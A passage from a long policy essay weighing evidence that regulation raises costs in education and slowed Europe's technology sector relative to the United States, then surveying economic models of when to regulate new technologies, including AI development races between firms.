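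Private schools offer a rough test of lighter regulation, since in many states they can hire unlicensed teachers, but their costs rose as well. Caplan argues that free public schools push private ones upmarket. A reader of his Econlib post agreed, saying that schools in Orthodox religious communities, where parents would never consider a public school, charge far less than public schools spend. The reader gave no figures, and donations often cover part of such schools' costs.

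In 1950 nuns, priests and brothers made up about 90% of the staff of Catholic schools, according to the National Catholic Educational Association, and worked for little more than room and board. They now make up less than 3%. The schools had to replace them with lay teachers who were paid closer to a normal salary, so their costs would have risen sharply whatever the government did.

### Does student aid raise tuition?

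In 1987 William Bennett, Ronald Reagan's education secretary, argued that federal aid was letting colleges raise their prices. The Education Department asked the 446 colleges with the biggest recent price rises why they had raised them, and their reasons ranged from inflation to federal aid (Farrington, 2026, *Why Colleges Raise Tuition*).

The best-known evidence for Bennett's view comes from the late 2000s, when Congress raised the limits on federal student loans. *Credit Supply and the Rise in College Tuition* (David Lucca, Taylor Nadauld and Karen Shen, 2019) compared colleges where many students had been borrowing the maximum with colleges where few had. Tuition rose by about 60 cents for each extra dollar of subsidised loans. The timing complicates this result, because the recession hit in the middle of these changes and states were cutting college budgets.

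*Does Federal Student Aid Raise Tuition?* (Stephanie Cellini and Claudia Goldin, 2014) compares for-profit colleges, many of which teach trades such as hairdressing. Colleges whose students could get federal aid charged about 78% more than similar colleges whose students could not, a difference roughly equal to the value of the aid. But colleges in the aid programme must also be accredited and follow federal rules, so compliance costs may explain some of the difference.

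Other researchers found much less. Lesley Turner (2017), in *The Economic Incidence of Federal Student Grant Aid*, studied Pell Grants, which go to students from poorer families. She found that colleges kept between a tenth and a fifth of the money by giving recipients smaller discounts of their own.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different kinds of aid at different kinds of college. Pell Grants reach only some students, so a college that raises its price for everyone to capture the grants will drive away students who don't receive them. Many public colleges also need a state board or legislature to approve an increase. A for-profit college where nearly every student gets aid faces neither constraint, and graduate schools faced neither after 2006, when Congress let their students borrow up to the full price of a course. Sandra Black, Jeffrey Denning and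 Lesley Turner (2023), in *PLUS or Minus?*, found that graduate programmes raised prices by more than half of the extra borrowing, and found no sign that more people enrolled.

Congress has since reversed that policy. From July 2026, new graduate students can no longer take out these loans and face fixed borrowing limits. If the loans were keeping prices high, the most expensive master's degrees should become cheaper, or at least stop rising in price.

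Subsidies therefore probably explain a good deal of the price of graduate and for-profit courses. They explain much less at public colleges, where most students enrol, and they explain little about schools, which charge no tuition.

### What happened when teaching went online

Andreessen claims that rules keep cheaper technology out of education. Online teaching is the best place to check, because the internet did get in.

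Online teaching can cut costs. Igor Chirikov and colleagues (2020), in *Online education platforms scale college STEM instruction with equivalent learning outcomes at lower cost*, randomly assigned 325 Russian engineering students to ordinary classes, online lectures with in-person discussion, or a fully online course. All three groups did about equally well in the exam. Compared with ordinary classes, the mixed version cost 15% to 19% less per student and the fully online course about 80% less, since one set of recorded lectures can serve any number of students.

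Less prepared students often do worse online. *Virtual Classrooms* (Bettinger and colleagues, 2017) compared online and in-person versions of the same courses at DeVry University, a large American for-profit college. Taking a course online lowered a student's grade by 0.44 points on a four-point scale and cut the chance of being enrolled the following semester by nine percentage points. Younger pupils did even worse. The *Online Charter School Study* (Stanford's Center for Research on Education Outcomes, 2015) found that pupils at full-time online schools fell behind similar pupils elsewhere by the equivalent of 180 days of maths teaching a year, about a whole school year. Charter schools are exempt from many of the rules that bind ordinary public schools, so regulation is unlikely to explain the gap. Unlike a video, a teacher in the room also makes pupils turn up and keep working.

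The savings have rarely reached students. Most colleges in a 2017 survey by Russell Poulin and Terri Taylor Straut, the *Distance Education Price and Cost Report*, charged the same tuition online as on campus. *Can Online Learning Bend the Higher Education Cost Curve?*, by David Deming and colleagues (2015), did find that colleges with more online students charged somewhat less. Georgia Tech is the best-known exception. Its online master's degree in computer science opened in 2014 at about $7,000, compared with roughly $45,000 for out-of-state students on campus. *Can Online Delivery Increase Access to Education?*, by Joshua Goodman, Julia Melkers and Amanda Pallais (2019), found that the program mostly attracted people who would not otherwise have taken any degree.

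Students' preferences are part of the reason online teaching hasn't taken over. According to federal figures, 15% of undergraduates studied entirely online in autumn 2019 and 44% a year later, when the pandemic had closed campuses. By autumn 2021 the share had fallen to 28%. Many students who had tried online teaching under relaxed rules went back to the classroom as soon as they could.

Yet their preference for campus may not be very strong. In *Estimating Students' Valuation for College Experiences*, Esteban Aucejo, Jacob French and Basit Zafar used a survey of Arizona State University students to estimate that the average student would pay about 4% of the yearly net cost of college to have classes in person, and another 8% for campus social life. A student with those preferences should choose a degree that costs 80% less. Few colleges offer one, in part because American online courses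 usually keep an instructor for every class, as DeVry's did, and so save little on teaching, the largest cost.

Federal student aid rules push colleges toward teaching that relies on instructors. Between 1992 and 2006, with some exceptions, students could not get federal aid at a college that taught more than half of its courses at a distance. Congress dropped that limit for online courses, but an online course still qualifies for full aid only if instructors have "regular and substantive" interaction with students, so a course taught entirely by software does not qualify.

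Western Governors University, a non-profit online university, charges a flat fee of roughly $8,000 a year, and its students work at their own pace with mentors instead of lecturers. In 2017 the Education Department's inspector general decided that too many of its courses lacked the interaction that rule required and recommended that it repay $713 million of federal aid. The department rejected the recommendation in 2019, but for 16 months any college thinking of teaching with fewer staff had a good reason to wait for the decision.

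## Did lighter rules put the United States ahead of Europe?

Comparing two rich economies should be a better test of light regulation than comparing colleges with software companies. Ted Cruz bases much of his case for leaving AI alone on a comparison of the United States with Europe. In September 2025, according to the Senate Commerce Committee, he said that the American and EU economies were "virtually identical" in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50% larger. He attributed the gap to technology and to the oil and gas that American companies learned to extract from shale, a dense rock. He said Europe had killed its technology industry with a "heavy-handed prior approval regulatory approach" to the internet.

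### How large the gap is

At market exchange rates, Cruz is nearly right. American GDP was $6.86 trillion in 1993, according to World Bank data in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for United States* (2025), and the EU's was $6.75 trillion, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for the European Union* (2025). By 2024, American GDP was $28.8 trillion and the EU's was $19.5 trillion, a 47% lead. In International Monetary Fund figures compiled by StatisticsTimes (2026), the lead was 51% in 2024 but only 41% in 2026, mostly because the euro has risen against the dollar.

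The choice of 1993 matters a great deal. The EU economy was 13% larger than the American one in 1992. By 2000 the American economy was 41% larger, and in 2008 the EU was ahead again, by 11%. Exchange rates caused most of these swings. One euro bought $0.92 in 2000 and $1.47 in 2008, according to Bruegel's *The European Union's remarkable growth performance relative to the United States*. A German bakery with steady sales of €1 million would have seen them grow in dollars from $920,000 to $1.47 million. Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, relies on the same kind of figure when he says that Europe has fallen from 90% of American GDP to 65% in ten or fifteen years. *Eurosclerosis or US Decline?* (Leusder, 2026) disputes his claim.

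Purchasing power parity (PPP) avoids this problem by using an exchange rate that equalises what money buys. According to Ackerman's *Europe's productivity keeps outpacing the US*, $100 bought £78.20 on the currency markets in 2024, but goods that cost $100 in America cost only £66.40 in Britain, so the PPP rate was £66.40 to $100. The table below uses World Bank figures from StatisticsTimes.

| The EU as a percentage of the US | 1993 | 2000 | 2008 | 2024 |
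|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP at market exchange rates | 98 | 71 | 111 | 68 |
| GDP at PPP | 100 | 93 | 97 | 96 |
| GDP per person at PPP | 61 | 61 | 67 | 73 |

At purchasing power parity, the US and EU economies were still almost the same size in 2024, and the EU's GDP per person had risen relative to America's. The US population grew about 31% between 1993 and 2024, while the EU's grew about 6%. This difference in population growth accounts for more than half of the change in the economies' relative size at market exchange rates.

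The World Bank applies today's list of 27 members to every year, so countries joining the EU don't distort the trend. The EU had 12 members in 1993, including Britain, which left in 2020. Adding Britain to both years would put Europe ahead in 1993 and cut the American lead in 2024 to about 24%. The change between 1993 and 2024 would be almost as large as it is without Britain.

The EU average also combines 27 countries with very different economic records, although the same EU digital laws apply to all of them. Bruegel finds that GDP per person in eastern members rose from 32% of the American level in 1995 to 55% in 2022. In western members it has stayed near 80% since 2004, while in southern members it fell from 73% in the early 2000s to 61% by the pandemic.

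Market exchange rates are still useful for comparing economic power. Frankel (2026), in *Europe, the US, and China*, notes that if America and China compete to put a naval base on a Pacific island, they pay at the market rate. Cruz's figure is therefore reasonable for that comparison, but it is a poor guide to whether regulation slowed Europe's output.

Output per hour worked is more useful for that purpose, because Europeans work fewer hours. Two standard calculations of it disagree. In *Challenging the Narrative of European Decline*, the economist Paul Krugman values each year's output at that year's prices and finds that workers in the euro area produced 86% as much per hour as Americans in 2000 and 87% as much in 2024. The OECD values every year's output at 2020 prices and finds that the EU fell from about 90% of the American level to 75% over the same period.

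### Why the two measures disagree

Suppose America and Europe each have 100 workers, and everyone earns $100 a day. A worker can bake 100 loaves a day, which sell for $1 each, or write one program, which sells for $100. People in both places spend a quarter of their income on software, and only Americans write it. Then programmers become twice as productive, and competition halves the price of a program.

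| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| American programmers | 50 | 50 |
| Programs written per day | 50 | 100 |
| Price of a program | $100 | $50 |
| American output at each year's prices | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| American output at the old prices | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| European output at either set of prices | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Programs bought in each economy | 25 | 50 |

In a simplified version of the model in Krugman's *Modeling the US-Europe Paradox (Very Wonkish)*, America's economy grows by 50% measured at the old prices and Europe's does not grow at all. Yet Europeans, like Americans, end up buying twice as many programs as before and the same amount of bread. Krugman argues that something similar happened after 2000. America specialised in technology, technology became cheaper, and European customers received much of the benefit.

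The economists Aghion, Bergeaud and Garicano disagree with Krugman in *The Mismeasurement of Europe's Productivity*. They argue that a series of comparisons at each year's prices can't measure growth, because the prices change along with the quantities. In the example, American output at each year's prices stays at $10,000 even though Americans write twice as many programs. With prices held constant, American output per hour has grown about 1.9% a year over the past three decades and French output per hour about 0.85%. They say Krugman's method makes that difference almost disappear.

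They also doubt that Europe shared fully in the gains. In Silicon Continent's *European stagnation is real*, Garicano and a co-author argue that technology companies do not pass all their savings on to customers, citing Apple's profit margin of about 40%. If the price of a program fell only to $70, American firms would keep $20 on each copy sold to Europe. Software companies also push up hairdressers' pay in San Francisco, but not in Germany, through the Baumol effect.

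Krugman has a strong answer to the claim that Americans kept the gains as profits and wages. Profits and wages together make up national income, which equals GDP, so if that were true, America's GDP at each year's prices would have pulled away from Europe's, and it hasn't (Krugman, *Europe Versus America*). American technology companies do book large profits in Ireland, where they count towards European GDP. The OECD reports that a version of Irish national income adjusted for such effects was €321 billion in 2024, against a GDP of €562 billion. The difference is less than 2% of the euro area's economy, too small to support the critics' case.

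Krugman also notes that, at constant 2020 prices, Dutch workers would have been 25% more productive than Americans in 2000, which he finds absurd. Aghion and his co-authors accept this result, replying that the Dutch may really have been ahead and then lost their lead.

Part of the disagreement may come from how statisticians adjust prices for quality. Ackerman cites economists at Germany's central bank who found that official mobile phone prices fell 16% in Germany and 50% in Italy between 2017 and 2021, although shop-scanner data showed the same price change in both. If American statisticians credit more improvement to new products than European ones do, America's growth will look faster. Aghion and colleagues reply that no proposed correction comes close to explaining a gap of about one percentage point a year for three decades. They also cite research by Robert Inklaar, who found that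 much of the mismatch comes from which products statisticians sample. That counts against Krugman's account as a full explanation, because his account depends on the mix of industries.

The Penn World Table, a database run by economists at the University of Groningen, tries to adjust for price differences across countries and over time together, but it hasn't settled the argument. Ackerman uses it to show that western European output per hour rose from 92% of the American level in the early 2010s to 94% in the early 2020s. An online analysis by jlprol, covering 2000 to 2023, finds that living standards in western and southern Europe kept pace with America's while output per hour fell behind. The two analyses cover different years and slightly different countries.

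Both sides agree that conventionally measured productivity has grown more slowly in Europe than in the United States for about three decades. They also agree that the two measures are suited to different questions, and that falling technology prices explain part of the mismatch. Yeh (2026), in the Richmond Fed briefing *Understanding the Debate on the US-Europe Paradox*, likewise treats the facts as settled and the effect on European welfare as the open question.

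Cruz's argument could hold under either answer, because both sides attribute much of the American lead to technology. Outsample's *Europe's Productivity Debate Needs Better Data* calculates that the American economy grew about 2% a year between 2000 and 2019, and that technology contributed 0.6 percentage points of that. The remaining 1.4 points almost match growth in the Netherlands outside technology, though Italy did much worse. But if Krugman is right, Europe lost the companies without losing much of the benefit, so whatever drove them away did less harm than Cruz suggests.

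Cruz also credits shale, which has nothing to do with internet policy. Cheap energy has helped American industry, and European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, according to Mario Draghi's 2024 report for the European Commission. In INET's *On the US-EU Debate*, James Galbraith, who distrusts both measures in the dispute, lists the oilfields of the Permian Basin among the things that support the American economy. The more of the American lead shale explains, the less of it can be due to digital rules.

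### When Europe's digital rules arrived

The United States pulled ahead of Europe in productivity growth well before Europe passed its strictest digital laws. Between 1995 and 2005, productivity growth sped up sharply in the United States but not in Western Europe, and economists usually credit heavy investment in information technology, according to the NBER paper *US versus European Productivity Growth and the ICT Boom* (2020). After 2005, growth slumped in both.

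| European law | Took effect | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Data Protection Directive | 1998 | Limited the use of personal data and made many firms notify a regulator |
| E-Commerce Directive | 2002 | Shielded websites from liability for users' posts until they knew of illegal content |
| ePrivacy Directive | 2003 | Restricted tracking and unsolicited email |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | 2018 | Tightened the 1998 rules and added large fines |
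| Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act | 2023–24 | Imposed duties on the largest platforms and on how websites handle illegal content |

Cruz's phrase "prior approval" does not describe how Europe regulated the early internet. The E-Commerce Directive barred governments from requiring advance authorisation for online services. It also protected those services from liability, though more narrowly than Section 230 protects websites in the United States. The 1998 privacy regime comes closest to his description, because regulators could check risky uses of data before they began.

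Europe's early privacy rules made online advertising there less effective. *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising*, by Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker (2011), used surveys of 3.3 million people who had or had not seen particular online adverts. After European countries adopted the ePrivacy rules, banner adverts there became about 65% less effective at making people want to buy, compared with adverts elsewhere. This could have left European start-ups with less money. American companies selling adverts in Europe faced the same problem, but they could also earn money at home.

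Telephone regulation may have mattered more than digital rules in the 1990s. Most EU countries kept national telephone monopolies until 1998, and many of their customers, like those in Britain, paid by the minute to go online. Supporters of light regulation can fairly cite this as evidence, but the remedy was to force the monopolies to admit competitors, as American regulators had been doing since the 1960s.

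Technology companies also cluster. Engineers and investors move to where other firms already are, so a small early advantage can last for decades. So America's policies of the 1990s could have had a lasting effect even if Europe's were only slightly worse. But clusters can also form without any difference in rules. Krugman notes that measured productivity growth differs more between California and the rest of the United States than between the United States and Europe. Federal internet law is the same in every state, and California is not known for light regulation.

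Japan also fits Cruz's argument poorly. Its digital rules have generally been lighter than the EU's, yet its output per hour fell from 73% of the American level in 2000 to 62% in 2024, according to the OECD. Between 1995 and 2024, output per hour grew 1.1% a year in both Japan and the EU, compared with 1.8% in the United States.

A second divergence fits the timing of the GDPR better. Between late 2019 and mid-2024, output per hour rose 6.7% in the United States and 0.9% in the EU, according to European Central Bank research cited by Silicon Continent. That difference is roughly a third of the gap that the OECD estimates has opened since 2000. The other two-thirds had opened by late 2019, before the GDPR was two years old.

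Even the recent third has other plausible causes. BNP Paribas' *European productivity* (2026) argues that America has pulled ahead mainly in crises, when the US government spent far more than Europe to support companies. It puts extra public support during the pandemic at 25.5% of GDP in America and about 4% in Europe. Europe then lost most of its cheap Russian gas in 2022. The paper does not separate these effects, and no one has convincingly separated them from the effect of digital rules.

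### Other explanations for Europe's missing technology giants

The Columbia law professor Anu Bradford argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that Europe fell behind in technology for four main reasons, and that strict digital regulation is not one of them.

First, Europe's single market is incomplete. An American start-up can sell to about 340 million people under one federal system and mostly in one language. A French start-up that wants to reach the whole EU has to deal with 24 official languages and national differences in tax, contract and consumer law.

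Capital is also scarcer in Europe. Companies there depend more on banks, which prefer to lend against buildings and machines that a young software firm doesn't have. Draghi's report, *The Future of European Competitiveness*, found that EU funds raised 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% for American funds. Nearly 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of more than $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

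Bradford also blames bankruptcy law. An American whose business fails can often clear most personal debts within months. In Germany this usually took six years until a 2020 reform, and a 2019 EU law now requires countries to let honest entrepreneurs clear their debts within three years. Someone who risks years of repayments has more reason to stay in a salaried job.

Her last cause is immigration. The National Foundation for American Policy, a think tank that favours immigration, reported in 2022 that immigrants had helped found 55% of America's start-ups worth $1 billion or more. Europe has attracted fewer of the world's ambitious engineers, in part because its universities and companies have offered them less.

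Bradford's timing argument is convincing, since Amazon, Google and Facebook all grew large before the GDPR. Her ranking of causes is weaker because she doesn't estimate how much each one contributed. Some of these causes may also be results of America's success, since investors and engineers go where the big companies already are. Two of the four, fragmented markets and bankruptcy law, are at least partly legal. Many of the barriers between EU countries are regulations, so her evidence is stronger against blaming digital rules than against blaming regulation in general.

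Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, puts more blame on regulation than Bradford does. He found that the EU has about 100 laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and he thinks they hurt young companies most. But he also stresses fragmented markets, scarce capital, expensive energy and skills gaps. He estimates that differences in productivity explain about 70% of the gap with the United States in GDP per person at PPP. Outside the main technology industries, EU productivity roughly kept pace with America's between 2000 and 2019. Only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies are European, a figure from his report that Gigafact (2025) repeats.

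Aghion and his co-authors, who defend Draghi's account of decline, list similar weaknesses: fragmented markets, small firms, shallow capital markets, slow adoption of digital tools and too few large technology companies. They don't mention digital rules. By mid-2026 the EU had carried out nearly a third of Draghi's recommendations, according to an Institut Montaigne count cited by BNP Paribas, so researchers may soon have some reforms to study.

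### What the GDPR cost

The best direct evidence that digital rules can reduce innovation comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Since May 2018 it has required companies to have a legal basis, such as a person's consent, to use personal data, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. Researchers can compare outcomes before and after that date, and in some cases they can use American firms as a comparison group.

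Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues (*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to disappear and halved the number of new ones. Many apps have hardly any users, so the loss of a third need not have mattered much. The fall in launches is more worrying because nobody knows in advance which apps will succeed, and if the same share of launches succeed, half as many launches produce half as many hits. Using a model of the app market, the researchers estimated that the GDPR would cut the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run.

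The study mainly compares the periods before and after the law, because the Play Store serves the whole world and has no group of apps the law left untouched. Google was also tightening its own rules for developers in those years. The estimate leaves out any benefits of better privacy, including those from the disappearance of apps that misused people's data.

In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared young technology firms in the EU with those in the United States. They found that after GDPR took effect, the number of weekly deals fell 17.6% in the EU relative to the United States, and the amount raised in an average deal fell 39.6%. These are large effects, but the data cover only the first few months, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. American venture capital was also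 booming in 2018, which would make Europe look worse by comparison. Investment in European start-ups rose to a record in 2021.

Existing companies used less data after the GDPR took effect. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Mert Demirer, Diego Jiménez Hernández and colleagues used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. After the law, EU firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms and did 15% less processing. They estimate that the GDPR had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data. That would add about 0.4% to the total costs of a firm that spends 2% of its budget on data, and much more for a company whose main business is data. Because the records come from a single provider, they can't show whether firms moved some data elsewhere. Persuading firms to keep less personal data was also one of the law's aims.

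The law also seems to have helped the largest American companies at first. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They tended to drop the smaller ones, which raised market concentration by 17% and increased the shares of Google and Facebook. By the end of 2018 the overall effect had faded, but it persisted in advertising.

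The GDPR covers any company that serves people in the EU, wherever the company is based, so the app and advertising results don't show that Europe drove its own firms away. A new European company is still likely to bear more of the burden, because most of its first customers live in the EU. An American company can grow at home first and hire privacy lawyers before it expands to Europe.

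## When to regulate a new technology: what economic models say

Studies of the GDPR measure the law's costs after it took effect. They can't show whether Europe should have acted sooner, later or not at all, because that depends on what officials knew at the time and how easily they could have reversed their decision.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of Aston University in Britain described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can change it easily but knows little about its effects. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

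American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923 because the lead made engines run more smoothly. By the 1970s, when researchers had good evidence that the lead harmed children, refineries and car makers had designed their products around it. The United States did not ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996. Some doctors had warned about lead poisoning in the 1920s, but early regulators often receive many warnings and have no reliable way to tell which ones are right.

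Supporters of light-touch regulation can cite the dilemma as a reason not to write rules before the technology is understood, and their opponents can cite it as a reason not to wait too long. Choosing between them means comparing the harm from regulating too early with the harm from regulating too late.

### The value of waiting

Delaying a decision has value when the decision is hard to reverse and better information is coming. Economists call this the option value of waiting. It can be an argument for or against early regulation, because a government can delay the technology while researchers study it or delay a rule while the technology spreads.

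*Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, by the economist Robert Pindyck (2006), describes reasons both to delay a rule and to adopt it early. A power company that has installed equipment to clean its smoke can't get the money back if the pollution turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time, so a government that waits to cut emissions can't undo the effects of the delay, which is a reason to act early. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits ignores both effects. According to Pindyck, both matter more when uncertainty is greater and when it will be resolved sooner.

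The economist Charles Sims notes that a policy's sunk costs and political inflexibility often matter more to its timing than the permanence of the damage. His finding comes from environmental policy and may not apply to a technology that could cause sudden, permanent harm. For example, a company can't recall an AI model once people have downloaded it, even though it can withdraw a chatbot within hours.

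### A worked example

Suppose a new technology is worth $10 billion a year for two years, or $7 billion a year under a rule that restricts it. There is a 10% chance that the technology is dangerous and does harm *H* each year. A rule in place from the start prevents all the harm. After the first year, everyone knows whether the technology is dangerous. For simplicity, next year's money counts as much as this year's.

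If the government acts at once and can never lift the rule, the total is 7 + 7 = 14. If it can lift the rule when the technology proves safe, the second year has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth 7. The expected total is then 7 + 9 + 0.7 = 16.7.

If the government waits, the first year is worth 10 − 0.1*H* on average. If a rule in the second year can still stop the harm, the government will impose it only when the technology is dangerous, so the second year is worth 9 + 0.7 = 9.7 and the total is 19.7 − 0.1*H*. If a later rule can't stop the harm, the government has no reason to impose one, so the second year is also worth 10 − 0.1*H* and the total is 20 − 0.2*H*.

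Waiting is better when its total is higher:

| | A later rule can stop the harm | A later rule cannot stop the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The rule can never be lifted | 19.7 − 0.1*H* > 14, so *H* is below 57 | 20 − 0.2*H* > 14, so *H* is below 30 |
| The rule can be lifted | 19.7 − 0.1*H* > 16.7, so *H* is below 30 | 20 − 0.2*H* > 16.7, so *H* is below 16.5 |

Someone who ignored the chance to learn would compare the rule's yearly cost of 3 with the average yearly harm of 0.1*H*, and would regulate once *H* passed 30. That threshold is right when the government can undo both the rule and the harm. It is also right when the government can undo neither, because the reason to wait and the reason to act early cancel out. When only the rule is permanent, the threshold rises to 57. With *H* at 50, waiting then causes an average harm of 5 in the first year, more than the rule would cost, but it is still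 better because it avoids the risk of a pointless permanent rule. When only the harm is permanent, the threshold falls to 16.5.

The threshold of 57 in the example depends on the assumptions that everyone learns the truth within a year and that the government could impose a rule later if it wanted to. If there is only an even chance that everyone learns the truth in that time, the threshold falls to 43.5. If the industry has an even chance of blocking a later rule, the threshold falls to 39.

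The probability of danger matters even more. If it were 0.1% instead of 10%, the figure of 57 would rise to about 6,000. So two people who agree about everything else can disagree about the rule because one thinks disaster is a hundred times more likely.

The best time to regulate thus depends on the size and likelihood of the harm, whether people can reverse it, how fast they learn, and how hard it is to lift a rule or impose one later. The example leaves out competition between developers, and it assumes that people learn just as much whether or not the technology is in use. Economists have built larger models to study both.

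### Learning by waiting

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. In their model, each industry can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. There is some chance of a disaster, meaning that the new technology proves to have many harmful uses. Some industries that have switched by then can't switch back, and the damage they do grows with the technology's power.

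An industry should switch to a new technology once the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That expected loss is the chance of a disaster that year, multiplied by the chance that the industry can't switch back and by the loss that would follow. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so more industries should switch, starting with those that would do the least damage. Adoption should usually start slowly and speed up.

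In one model's numerical example, a new technology has a 20% chance of ever causing a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. If a disaster happened, half of the industries that had switched to the new technology would be stuck with it. If the new technology improves 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, the best rollout would take about 40 years to reach every industry. If it improves 3.8% a year, the best rollout would take almost 60 years.

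In the model, a better technology spreads more slowly for two reasons. First, the damage also grows faster. Second, the two economists discount future income by 4% a year, so with growth of 3.8%, next year's gains are worth almost as much as this year's and little is lost by waiting. At that growth rate, a permanent loss that starts at $1 a year and grows with the technology is equivalent to losing about $500 today, compared with about $71 if growth is 2.6%.

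The result is sensitive to the discount rate. Using 6% instead of 4% in Acemoglu and Lensman's formula brings full adoption forward to about 24 years for the faster technology and about 31 for the slower one. The paradox disappears from the example because the faster technology now spreads sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that when the damage is small compared with an industry's output, faster improvement should speed up adoption whatever the discount rate.

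Companies in the model adopt the technology too fast because they ignore some of the harm to others. The government could correct this by taxing each industry's use of the technology according to the harm it might do. A simpler policy, called a regulatory sandbox, lets low-risk industries use the technology freely and bars the others until the danger looks small. The waivers in Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act are a different idea. In the model, some sandbox is always better than no policy, although officials have to know roughly which industries are dangerous.

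Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however widely people use the technology. This is a weak point because many faults appear only when large numbers of people use a product. Li Gan (2026) reviews such models in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* and reports that when people learn from adoption, faster adoption is generally better. Acemoglu and Lensman also acknowledge that faster adoption could be best if other rules prevented misuse.

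### Learning by doing

A rule that keeps a technology out of use may also prevent anyone from finding out whether the technology is safe. In the worked example, the government then never gets the evidence it needs to lift the rule, so the thresholds for a rule that can be lifted go back to 57 and 30, the same as for a permanent one.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a company chooses each year how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back. Scaling up teaches people about the technology's effects but risks locking in a harmful technology. Waiting may also teach them something, but it postpones the benefits.

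One recommendation from economic modeling is a cap on how fast a company can scale up a new technology, which the government adjusts as evidence comes in. The government sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the company itself with only the information it has. If the company, which may know more, stays below the cap, it has probably found something worrying. Since it cares less about harm than the public does, the public would want it to hold back too. If the company goes right up to the cap, it has gone no further than the government would have chosen. The cap therefore gives the best guarantee against bad outcomes even when officials can't tell what the company has learned. Of the policies that give this guarantee, it is the only one the government would never have a reason to abandon partway through.

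An earlier paper by the same two economists, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), recommended a fixed tax on risky research together with a firm limit on experiments. Both proposals work only if officials can measure and enforce the limit. A limit also doesn't help when a company is already more cautious than the public would like, perhaps because it fears lawsuits.

In 2023 a group of researchers and public figures signed an open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the call now looks premature, because more powerful systems caused no significant harm in the years that followed and building them taught people a great deal. The knowledge gained is a good argument for learning by doing. The lack of harm is a weaker argument against the pause, because a technology with a 10% chance of being dangerous will turn out safe nine times out of ten, whether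 or not caution was sensible.

Gan models an AI company that reaches its most advanced system in 18 months at full speed, and finds that slowing down reduces the total danger only if safety research gains enough from the extra time. Some of the danger comes from each new advance, and slowing down doesn't remove it. The rest builds up every month that a powerful model is in use, and slowing down makes that period longer.

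In one of Gan's scenarios, the company moves computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly early on, without slowing its progress. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. The best policy Gan tested that also slowed the company's progress lowered the risk by less than one percentage point more. These results depend on assumed risks. The case for slowing down is also stronger if customers couldn't use the computing power freed when a research programme finishes.

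Companies have their own reasons to wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Gaurav Tewari, 2026) models a firm deciding whether to install an AI system now, run a small trial or do nothing yet. Faster progress in AI can make waiting the better choice if a system installed now would benefit little from later advances. Tewari is a venture investor, and the paper has no data on real firms. The model suggests another reason why hospitals and schools might adopt AI slowly, so slow adoption alone wouldn't confirm Andreessen's claim that regulation is holding them back.

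### When developers race

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) try to explain why.

In one model, two firms each keep improving a technology until they decide to stop for good. A firm earns more when it is ahead, but improving the technology further risks a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits. The danger ends once both have stopped. If the risk is low, each firm prefers to keep going whatever its rival does, but if the risk is high, each prefers to stop only if the other stops too.

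If each firm can see at once when the other stops, the race eventually ends, though it goes at least as far as a monopolist would have gone. It ends at a point where a firm knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and want to stop too. If firms learn of a stop only after a delay, the first to stop falls behind while the danger continues, so both may race until disaster strikes.

Trust also matters, because a firm may fear that its rival would never stop. Suppose one unit of time in the model is a year. In one example, it then takes two years on average to notice that a rival has stopped, while disaster is expected after only one year of further development. Under the model's formulas, disaster is certain if each firm thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Between about 9% and 17%, the firms may either stop or race to disaster. Above about 17%,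 disaster becomes less likely as trust grows. These thresholds are low partly because the example is so dangerous.

Faster monitoring doesn't always help. A firm loses less by stopping first, but each firm is also more tempted to keep going until it sees the other stop.

This gives governments a reason to act even if every developer understands the danger. An inspector who could quickly confirm that a company had stopped might achieve much of what a legal limit would. But the model has only two firms, and neither can resume development after stopping. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could resume, the limit on the race would no longer hold. They also consider the case where the danger continues after development stops, in which higher background risk can lengthen the race because the firms have less to lose.

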